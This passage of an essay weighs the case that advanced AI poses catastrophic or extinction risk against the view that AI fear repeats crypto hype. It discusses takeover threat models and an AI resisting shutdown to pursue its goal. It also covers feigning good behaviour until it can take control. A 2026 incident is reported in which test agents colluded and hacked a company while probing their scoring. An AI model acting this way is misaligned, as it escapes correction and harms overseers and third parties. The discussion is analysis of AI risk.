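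In a separate survey in the same report, more than 11,000 executives named the five biggest threats to their own countries over the next two years. AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam, and an asset bubble came first in Iraq and Saudi Arabia. The bubble came second in Kuwait, as AI did in Saudi Arabia. These answers concern national threats, and a property bubble would count as much as a crypto one, but they show that a global average can hide large differences between countries over whether AI or an asset bubble is the nearer danger.

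### The list at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours ranks problems by how much good an additional person could do by working on them. It has put risks from advanced AI first for several years, and its other priorities include engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping the world handle the arrival of AI that matches people at most tasks. Atomically precise manufacturing, the kind of nanotechnology that worried Joy, remains on its longer list of problems but well below the top, and cryptocurrency is not among its priorities.

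This ranking differs from Ord's because it is also based on how neglected and how solvable each problem is. Crypto's omission is therefore a judgement about where one more person should work, and someone could agree with it while believing that crypto does a good deal of harm but is not neglected.

### What crypto's absence shows

The lists of 2000, 2002 and 2008 came out before Bitcoin existed, so their omission of crypto is not evidence about its risk. Ord and 80,000 Hours drew up theirs when crypto was well known, but both give priority to extinction and other permanent losses, which crypto has no obvious direct way to cause. A technology that doesn't meet that standard is left out before anyone estimates its lesser harms, so a reader can't tell from the list whether its author thought crypto was nearly harmless or might set off a world recession.

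An omission is also different from a low score. Ord listed asteroids and comets in his table at about 1 in 1,000,000 because he judged the risk to be very small, but nobody recorded such a judgement for crypto. Sandberg and Bostrom had the same difficulty in 2008, when they could not tell which blank answers meant zero.

The lists also sort catastrophes by their immediate cause. If a government paid for nuclear weapons with stolen crypto and then used them, the deaths would count under nuclear war. If a terrorist used crypto to buy the equipment for a pathogen, the deaths it caused would count under engineered pandemics. Some of AI's risk can also be counted under other entries, as the Forum suspects happened in its respondents' short-term answers, but AI has its own entry for the rest. Ord calls things that raise the danger from other sources "existential risk factors", and his main example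 is war between great powers. His table would not show how much crypto contributed in this way.

Still, Ord and the researchers at 80,000 Hours spent years looking for ways humanity might lose its future, including some very unlikely ones, and they had every chance to notice crypto. Its absence from their rankings is a reason to think that a direct route from crypto to extinction is hard to find. It is much weaker evidence about indirect routes, and hardly any about financial harm, which they were not trying to rank. When the Forum asked about severe harm of any kind in 2016, respondents rated blockchain above the average for emerging technologies. A survey that asked the 2008 questions about crypto, with separate answers for a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction, would show how much of its absence is due to the rankings' threshold for harm.

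## The case that advanced AI is unlike any other technology

Buterin (2023), a prominent figure in the crypto industry, argues in *My techno-optimism* that AI differs in kind from every other technology. The essay responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shares most of that enthusiasm. He thinks the benefits of technology are so large that even a decade of delay would be very harmful, and arguments for slowing down make him uneasy. But he makes an exception for AI because he regards it as a new kind of mind, thinks a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone, and fears that AI could make a tyranny permanent.

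Buterin discusses blockchains mainly as one of the defensive technologies he would like people to develop faster, and he did not set out to rank AI against crypto. As a founder of Ethereum, he has an interest in presenting blockchains that way, but his reasons for fearing AI don't depend on any view of crypto.

### Which past cases resemble AI

Buterin groups AI with the origin of life, multicellular life surpassing single cells, humans surpassing monkeys, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution, in which machines overtook human muscle. Many people who dismiss the danger call AI "just another technology". Buterin takes this to mean that it belongs in a much larger group with social media, encryption, contraception, telephones, aeroplanes, guns, the printing press and the wheel. These inventions shifted power and harmed people who depended on the old order, but on balance the pessimists turned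 out to be wrong.

This disagreement is about the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. *The Technology Bucket Error* (2023), an essay shared during an online debate about pausing AI, rejects "technology" as a reference class. The word covers ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors and computer viruses, which have little in common except that they tend to extend what people can do. Lists of inventions that proved doubters wrong also tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments have restricted without obviously holding the world back. The essay suggests that "weapon" or "alien mind" would describe AI just as accurately as "technology" does, and each label leads to a different forecast.

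Some readers objected that a broad class supplies many cases, whereas anyone can choose a narrow one to get the answer they want. Buterin's class is open to this objection, since it has only four members, and none involves a species designing its own successor. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. This example weakens the comparison with humans and monkeys, but it also shows that a growing population can cause a mass extinction as a side effect, without hostility.

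In *AI Safety: Technology vs Species Threats*, the technology investor Elad Gil calls a threat "technology-level" if humanity would survive the worst case and "species-level" if it could kill everyone. Present AI poses technology-level threats. Someone might use it to black out a power grid, or it might help design a virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. Many people could die, but the survivors could shut down every data centre and start again. Crypto is also a technology-level threat by this test. AI differs because Gil expects it to become a species-level threat after up to two breakthroughs: systems that write and improve their own code without help, and robots good enough to let those systems act in the physical world.

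### From a goal to a takeover

The usual explanation of how AI could threaten the whole human species begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any goal. Buterin names two, acquiring resources and staying safe. Suppose a developer trains a system to prove as many theorems as possible. It could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and prevent a shutdown, even though nobody gave it either aim and it feels no fear of death. People could get in the way of both aims, because they use resources that it could use and they might turn it off.

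Buterin argues that nobody knows how to give the system a goal of protecting people that would hold up in unexpected situations. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if developers build one with anything like today's methods.

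A blockchain has no comparable aim. If a thief manipulates the price data that a lending contract relies on, the contract will still sell the borrower's collateral, because it only carries out an instruction and will not look for another way to recover the loan. Programmers write a smart contract line by line, and other programmers can read it. A trained AI model arguably follows fixed rules too, since it is a long list of numbers that a computer multiplies in a set order, and Gil mentions sceptics who ask why anyone should be scared of maths. But developers adjust those numbers until the model performs well, and they cannot reliably tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation.

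The Bitcoin network uses as much electricity as some countries do. People supply that electricity because they earn coins for it, and when the coins no longer cover the bill, they switch off their machines and the network does nothing to stop them. The network is therefore not seeking resources, although its electricity use can look that way.

An AI model is a set of files, so a system with access to enough computers could run many copies of itself, each able to do different work. An extra copy of a blockchain, by contrast, makes the ledger harder to destroy but gives it no new abilities. Gil thinks natural selection would favour the AI copies that seize the most computing power and energy, whatever goal the original had, so dangerous behaviour can emerge without any system reasoning its way to it. ForkLog, a crypto news site, reports that in February 2026 a developer known as Sigil described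 an AI agent meant to earn money, improve itself and replicate. Buterin objected that such agents put more distance between AI systems and human feedback. He expects them to produce mostly worthless content for now, but thinks more powerful ones could make an outcome hostile to humans irreversible.

The claim that AI could improve itself is more contested. A blockchain changes only when people write new software and its operators choose to install it. An AI system that could do AI research might improve its successors much faster, and Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

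The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that such increases continue past the human level. Alexander's reply is strong, but it does not settle how fast a system could improve. A Go program can improve by playing millions of games against itself because it has all the rules, but a system studying how a drug affects people has to wait for the trial.

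Finally, a capable AI system could respond to attempts to stop it. A virus evolves around a vaccine without knowing the vaccine exists, but an AI system might read the plan for containing it and then hide, move to other computers or persuade someone to help. Bitcoin adjusts only the difficulty of adding a block, which its software resets about every two weeks so that new blocks keep arriving roughly ten minutes apart. This helped the network keep working in 2021, when China banned Bitcoin mining and many machines went offline. But the software would have made the same adjustment after a power cut, and it was people who moved the machines abroad.

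### The sudden and the gradual route

A takeover could be sudden. A system whose goals conflict with those of its developers might behave well while they could still correct it, then take over once it was strong enough. People would have little warning, since good behaviour would look the same whether or not the system shared their goals. The faster AI improves itself, the more plausible a sudden takeover becomes, so Pinker's point about experiments is mainly an objection to that route.

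In the gradual route, companies and armies hand decisions to AI because it decides faster or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. This can happen without a plot or a decisive victory. Buterin applies this argument to whole civilisations, and expects those in which humans take a lesser role to outperform those in which humans insist on control. He thinks the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where people give orders to machines far more intelligent than themselves, is unstable. He asks readers whether, if they were legally the slave of an eight-year-old child, they could talk the child into signing a paper that frees them.

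Such a future might be comfortable. When Buterin asked people which fictional world with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of Iain Banks's novels. Its human citizens live for about 400 years in good health, but machines called Minds run everything, and Buterin thinks the people are little more than pets. This could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but readers who care mainly about health and comfort may not consider it a catastrophe.

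Society can also come to depend on a blockchain, for example if a country's banks use one to settle payments. Replacing it might be slow and expensive, but people would still decide whether to do it. In the gradual route, people would have handed that kind of decision to AI as well.

By December 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing openly about "handoverism", deliberately letting AI systems take charge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject it. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, with well-behaved systems keeping the others too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The only acceptable alternative Mowshowitz sees is not to build superintelligence. The dispute suggests that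 the people building AI see the gradual route as a real prospect, but it doesn't show whether they could later take back control.

### Tyranny without end

Buterin's third reason is that AI could let a few people control a whole country, even if no AI system has goals of its own. He quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", which means that no ruler can watch everyone. Even a despot has to delegate to local officials, who may be lazy or kind. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle for rulers, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on how many people they can watch. He notes that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that similar tools would give such control to a political elite of 500, or a board of five.

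Rulers also need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Buterin credits such refusals with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. An army of robots would remove this check. Making AI reliably obedient would reduce the danger of a rogue system but could increase the danger from dictators, because the AI would obey them too.

A public blockchain could help a government trace its opponents' payments, but the government would still need officials to interpret the records and police to make the arrests, whereas AI might do both jobs.

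The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the tyranny would last forever. Surveillance might prevent a revolt, but it would not stop a ruler from dying or the ruler's heirs from fighting each other. A country under perfect control could also lose a war to a freer one. To meet Bostrom's definition, the regime would have to control the world or outlast every rival. Buterin claims only that a totalitarian regime "may well" manage this, and there is no historical test of the claim because no past regime had comparable tools.

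This fear also shapes his view of the remedies. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which well-meaning companies build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as a nationalist race for dominance, because each group expects to be the good one. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he fears that large political campaigns to regulate AI could also have authoritarian results.

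### Whether anyone would survive

Buterin accepts that climate change, an artificial pandemic or a nuclear war could do terrible harm, but he expects many "islands of civilization" to remain and rebuild. He thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, and he doubts that even a colony on Mars would be safe. The reasoning is that an intelligent enemy, unlike a disaster, could search for survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, gives some reason to doubt so sharp a contrast, noting that past natural cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

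In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

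| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | People live too far apart, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Possibly, with a combination of pathogens | Isolated communities would escape infection |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | Yes, with a few hundred megatons | Someone would have to make the gases without being noticed |

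Human extinction is very hard to achieve, as the figures for pathogens show. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Even one that killed all but one person in a million would leave 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, AI would then have to find the remaining communities and kill them by some other means.

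Vermeer concludes that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. He thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about but does not rule it out, and he thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

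The study only partly supports Buterin. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's finding that greenhouse gases present "a true extinction threat" and its admission that AI's role in such a plan is unclear. A sufficiently determined group of people might therefore leave no survivors either. The survivors argument is stronger for pathogens, because killing the last isolated groups would take an organised and persistent effort. RAND also notes that methods could be combined, so a pathogen would not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres.

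In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND tested the wrong scenario, because conquerors rarely kill everyone before they take control. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI system that gained control of the world in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including kill everyone.

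The objection is good because it identifies a much easier first step, but the Dutch example needs some care. The bombing followed four days of fighting against a large invading army, so the Dutch were not surrendering to a threat alone. They also regained their freedom five years later because Germany had enemies elsewhere, whereas a global takeover would leave no outside power to reverse it. RAND chose to study only human extinction, so its conclusions have little bearing on a permanent loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) finds that people mean different things by "doom", and some mean only extinction. Much of the apparent disagreement between RAND and its critics comes from that difference.

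### Machines that still need people

Richards and colleagues wrote their essay after hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They call extinction by a rogue superintelligence "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. People supply its electricity and chips and maintain its data centres. A superintelligent system would presumably know that it depends on people and protect them, much as people protect the plants that make their oxygen.

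Instrumental convergence also implies that an AI system has a reason to keep people alive as long as it depends on them to keep it running. Gil agrees that until robots can replace human workers, an AI system that killed everyone would not survive either. Vermeer includes independence from human maintenance among his four requirements. The danger of extinction therefore depends heavily on how soon machines can mine ore, make chips and repair power stations without people.

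Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics is advancing more slowly than software. They see each major stage of automation as a chance for people to notice the danger and intervene. Gil is more worried. He expects people to build the robots for ordinary commercial reasons, such as making houses cheaper, and describes giving AI a physical form as a one-way door. If every stage is profitable, people may notice the danger and continue anyway.

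The dependence argument is also weaker against a loss of control than against extinction. An AI system that needed human workers might pay, deceive or threaten them. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it could raise the money by hacking banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Richards and colleagues respond that the best defence against manipulation is to tackle the scams and false information that AI already produces. That would help against familiar methods, but a system more capable than humans might find new ones.

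Richards et al. object to making research on extinction a global priority because they think this would draw attention from surveillance, lost jobs and other present harms. They don't want all such research to stop. *A response to the Richards et al* answers that their objection depends on extinction being extremely unlikely. It adds that much of the work on extinction and present harms overlaps, since methods for understanding what AI systems are doing would also help against false information.

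### The trouble with long stories

Buterin himself calls the extinction scenario speculative, and he advises people to be wary of speculative hypotheses that involve complex, multi-step stories. His caution is reasonable because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of Vermeer's four requirements had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. At 90% each it would be about 66%, and at 10% each only 1 in 10,000. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore produce very large disagreements about the overall chance.

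But meeting one of these requirements makes the others more likely, because a system clever enough to deceive its developers would probably also be good at gaining control of physical systems. There may also be more than one path to disaster. If three independent paths each had a 6% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 17%. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several kinds of event in which all or almost all humans die, and stresses that none of them is inevitable. Listing possible paths is useful for prevention, but the number of paths listed doesn't show how probable any of them is.

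In 2023 Buterin thought the arguments that AI could cause human extinction were worth at least a little worry because they had survived more than a decade of scrutiny. Surviving criticism is weaker evidence than passing a test, and until recently there were few AI systems on which anyone could test the early steps of these arguments.

### What 2026 adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that those 700 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

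The Hugging Face attack is evidence for the first part of the mechanism. The agents found that access to someone else's computers would help with their task, and they went after it although nobody had asked them to. They also worked together in a way that their developer had not intended. The agents chose their own targets, whereas people chose the targets when thieves stole large sums by exploiting errors in smart contracts.

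The incident is also relevant to the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on, because a checkpoint works only if somebody notices that the system has reached it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses OpenAI of covering things up and disclosing only what outsiders forced it to. The company's conduct matters because a careless developer makes every other safeguard less reliable.

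The attack is much weaker evidence about the later steps. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so their hacking is not surprising, and trying to understand a scoring system is far from trying to survive or to rule. The agents ran on computers that people owned and maintained, and they controlled no robots or weapons. They showed no sign of two of Vermeer's four requirements, the objective of extinction and the ability to survive without people. One incident also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs.

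News from November 2026 is more about AI's capabilities than its goals. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's AI system Claude. Nobody had verified the proof when the article was published. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned the same month that forthcoming systems could automate AI research and that people might lose control of them. If the proof holds, it will strengthen the case that AI does not stop at the human level, at least in mathematics, where a system can make progress without waiting for experiments. It would not show whether such a system would try to take control. Buterin, who cited progress on the same problem that month as a sign of how fast AI is moving, said he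 had only medium confidence in his views about where it is going.

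## The case that fear of AI repeats the hype around crypto

Many critics of the technology industry think the fear of AI comes more from salesmanship than from evidence. During the crypto boom of 2020 and 2021, founders and investors promised to replace banks and rebuild the internet. Token prices then collapsed, and several large crypto companies failed. When some of the same people began to promote AI, the critics thought they recognised the pattern. In June 2023, Castor and Gerard, two journalists known for their criticism of crypto, called AI "the same grift".

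Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that AI had attracted hype and "maybe some grifting" of the kind found in crypto. He complained that the hype was obscuring the science, but he did not doubt the technology, and he wanted a more scientific approach to human-level AI because he thought it so important. Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, thought the comparison with crypto reasonable as far as funding went.

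The sceptics' case is that outsiders cannot inspect a company's unreleased models, so they depend on the word of people who gain money, attention or influence if AI seems immensely powerful. Crypto showed how badly people with similar incentives can mislead the public, and sometimes themselves. Sceptics can accept that AI is useful and that the people warning about it are sincere. But if the warnings would be just as loud if the danger were small, hearing them is no reason to be afraid.

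This case combines four arguments: the same investors promoted both technologies, warnings of doom serve as advertising, earlier technologies fell short of similar claims, and investment in AI looks like a bubble. Any of these could be true without the others, and some have little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

### Investors who moved from crypto to AI

The two industries share some investors and executives. Castor and Gerard point to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that published an admiring profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, and later deleted it. By June 2023 Sequoia was promoting AI instead. Paradigm, a firm that had specialised in crypto, widened its focus to include AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes to confirm they are human.

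Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and hope that a few will succeed enormously, so they have reason to enter any field that is growing fast. Sequoia backed Apple and Google as well as FTX. Suppose investors like these had a 90% chance of moving into AI if it was about to transform the economy, and an 80% chance if it was a fad. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw the investors move in, should raise the probability of a transformation from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The figures are invented, but they show why investors' eagerness is weak evidence either way.

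In 2023 the crypto analyst Noelle Acheson welcomed the departure of venture capitalists from crypto. She wrote that easy money had led to unrealistic valuations and some atrocious behaviour, and that a tighter market would leave stronger companies. She expected the hype about AI to end in disappointment too, but thought both technologies would have real effects, different from the ones their promoters advertised.

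Some investors who promoted both technologies do not fear AI. Marc Andreessen's firm raised billions of dollars for crypto, and in 2023 he wrote that AI would save the world and dismissed the idea that it might kill everyone. Buterin and Bankman-Fried are better examples for Castor and Gerard, because both made fortunes in crypto and took AI doom seriously. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, also owned a stake in the AI company Anthropic. His fraud is a good reason to distrust his word, but other people had been making the arguments about AI since before Bitcoin existed.

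### Whether the warnings are advertising

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might threaten humanity and that the government should license large developers such as OpenAI. Around the same time, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if he disliked the European Union's rules. Castor and Gerard think the two statements show that he wanted investment, a reputation for building something awesomely powerful, and regulations that would keep competitors out.

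Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a broader version of this argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomers" and "boosters" both believe AI is coming soon and cannot be stopped, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. Claiming that a system could kill everyone also implies that it is very powerful. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders present themselves as the only ones who can protect humanity from what they are building. ITWeb's opinion article *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who should supervise it.

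Bender is right that the two groups share a premise. But two engineers can agree that a dam holds a huge amount of water and still disagree about whether it will burst, and people in the valley need to know which engineer is right. Hanna makes the more practical complaint that many of the people who warn about AI work in the industry and do not oppose building it. Her example is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which humanity dies. She says he works at OpenAI, but he had left the company a year before the scenario was published.

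The main problem with the advertising theory is that the warnings predate the products. Bostrom put superintelligence on his list of threats in 2002, when nobody was selling anything close to one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the catastrophe story in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. But its first footnote cites a paper on the motives of advanced AI that Bostrom wrote in 2012, three years before OpenAI was founded. Even Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disasters including an attack by AI. Castor and Gerard quote this to mock him, but it suggests that he was worried six years before ChatGPT.

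Charities can also profit from alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which depends on donations. Castor and Gerard regard fundraising as one of his few achievements, but they stress that he is "completely sincere". They also look at the funding of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction and got about 90% of its money from one foundation, Open Philanthropy. This funding helps explain why the statement was so prominent, but not why so many researchers agreed with it. The number of signatures may exaggerate the agreement, because some signatories meant less than the words suggest. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, signed the statement and then qualified his support.

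Warnings from people who resign are harder to explain as advertising, because these people give up their jobs and often criticise their former employers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that helped to make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products". When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, a statement that is also hard to explain as advertising for Anthropic.

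An open letter from July 2026 is weaker evidence because its signatories included founders of Anthropic, and an enforced slowdown could protect a company that is already ahead. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Still, the political response has gone beyond a licensing system that would suit large companies. According to Common Dreams, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Companies might welcome some fear as publicity, but few would choose a campaign that led legislators to propose banning their main product.

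The sceptics are right that the volume of the warnings proves little. Lichtenberg reports that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar post and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic seven months earlier. The danger is very unlikely to have grown a hundredfold in seven months, but the public had turned against data centres, which gave Coxon a more receptive audience. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so this is a reason to ignore view counts and judge the arguments.

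Crypto promoters attracted buyers by telling them they would miss the chance to become rich. Hanna thinks AI hype depends on the same fear of missing out, since its promoters tell managers, teachers and students that the world will leave them behind. But crypto promoters seldom attracted buyers by warning that Bitcoin might cause human extinction, so the comparison fits the promises about AI much better than the warnings.

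### Failed promises and false alarms

In *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, Stephen Diehl, a programmer and critic of crypto, defends the public's distrust. He lists the disappointments of the past decade: cryptocurrencies, the metaverse, the gig economy, social media, and the companies Theranos and WeWork. He thinks the technology industry has broken too many promises to be given the benefit of the doubt. Bender makes a related complaint about "citations to the future", her term for when promoters excuse a product's faults by describing what a later version will do, as if a carmaker sold a car that does 35 miles to the gallon by saying that a future model will do 50.

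Diehl's list mixes products that did not work with products that worked and did harm. Theranos's blood tests failed, and hardly anyone visits the metaverse. But billions of people use social media, which Diehl blames for misinformation, mental illness and even genocide. The failures are a reason to doubt that AI will be powerful, but the harmful successes are a reason to fear what will happen if it is. The whole list is therefore a reason to be suspicious of promises that AI will cure all diseases, but no particular reason to relax about its dangers.

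Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, quotes Jeffrey Ding, who has studied AI policy since 2017 and says that people around him have always thought human-level AI was two years away. But in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made predictions about the next five years, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical ones "eerily accurate". His predictions about the effects on society were much less accurate. This is awkward for both sides, because it suggests that people who worry about AI can predict what it will be able to do better than how it will affect the world.

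Another common argument is that fears of AI will come to little, as earlier fears of railways, electricity and the millennium bug did. AI has already produced false alarms. In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI-controlled US military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he kept stopping it from destroying targets. Castor and Gerard explain that no simulation had taken place and that the colonel who told the story had been describing a thought experiment.

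Anyone can answer a list of false alarms with a list of warnings that people ignored for too long, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol. A few examples show only that people sometimes worry needlessly. To learn how often alarms are false, someone would have to collect all of them, including the forgotten ones, and nobody has done so.

The old alarms were also mostly about smaller dangers. Some Victorian doctors thought the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but they did not expect railways to cause human extinction. A closer comparison is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it opened in 2008, a few people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists examined the idea and explained why this would not happen. In the case of AI, Hinton and other leading researchers share the fear.

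The millennium bug is a poor example of a needless alarm. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. ITWeb says talk of an apocalypse made a repairable fault seem beyond human control, but acknowledges that the repair took a great deal of work. Programmers knew what to change and changed it in time, whereas AI developers have no agreed way to make a superintelligent system safe. The bug therefore supports ITWeb's view that people should look for practical remedies, but it does not show that they can safely ignore the risk from AI.

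There is also reason to discount the perfect record of false alarms about extinction, because everyone now alive would see a history in which humanity survived even if the past danger had been much greater than people believed. The record is more informative about smaller catastrophes, because people survive them and can count them.

Few prominent people have predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has already passed. The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was slow to release in full in 2019, because the company was worried about fake news and spam rather than extinction. Some campaigners proposed strict controls on models no more powerful than ones already in public use, which now looks excessive. But calling for caution is different from predicting disaster, just as someone can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Sceptics fairly object to warnings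 with no date, because no amount of waiting could refute them. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be shown to be wrong until 2043.

### What a bubble would show

Crypto start-ups raised almost $50 billion over 2021 and 2022 but less than $10 billion in 2023, according to figures Sloan cites. Sales of NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership of things such as pictures, fell by more than 90% from their peak. Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, thought in 2024 that AI might go the same way. He said every bubble has a compelling story, and this time it was a coming surge in profits.

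A bubble is a mistake about price, and when it bursts, the technology can still do what it did before. Suppose that an AI company's future profits justify a value of $100 billion, but investors value it at $300 billion. When they notice, its shares fall by two thirds, but its models are as capable as they were the day before. After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value, but the internet went on to transform shopping, news and politics. In 1954 small investors in Salt Lake City bid up the shares of uranium companies, many of which never produced any ore. That boom soon collapsed, but its collapse did not make nuclear weapons less dangerous.

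The cause of a crash in AI shares would be more informative than the crash itself. If customers cancelled their subscriptions because the systems could not do the work, that would be good evidence that the technology was weak. But shares could also fall because competition pushed prices so low that nobody made much profit, even as more people used powerful AI.

A bubble can even increase the danger for a time. Investors pay for data centres that nobody would otherwise build, and a company that has promised them rapid growth has less reason to delay a release for safety tests. A crash would probably slow AI development by making money scarce, but the chips and the published models would remain, and other people could buy or use them cheaply. Diehl thinks a fall in AI shares might also harm the wider economy, but that is separate from the danger the bubble argument is supposed to refute.

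### What people use AI and crypto for

Crypto has found some lasting uses. Most owners still hold it as an investment, but traders use stablecoins to move dollars between exchanges, and people in countries with high inflation use them to save or to receive money from abroad. Criminals use them too. In July 2025 the United States passed a law on stablecoins, and by 2026 some payment companies were settling transactions with them. Even so, most people can get through an ordinary week without crypto.

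AI has spread much further than crypto. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 essay. Doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, and programmers use it to write routine code. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become "a niche like crypto that most people can ignore". Castor and Gerard wrote in 2023 that the technology "does things", and Diehl agrees that critics weaken their case by denying that AI has any uses, although he suspects that much of the office work it speeds up was already worthless.

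They also called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" and thought AI was nowhere near able to destroy humanity. Bender similarly describes a language model as a system for modelling which pieces of words go together. That fairly describes how developers begin training these models, but they then train them further by rewarding success at tasks. How a system learned does not limit what it can do. OpenAI's agents were built on models that began with this kind of training, and they still got into Hugging Face.

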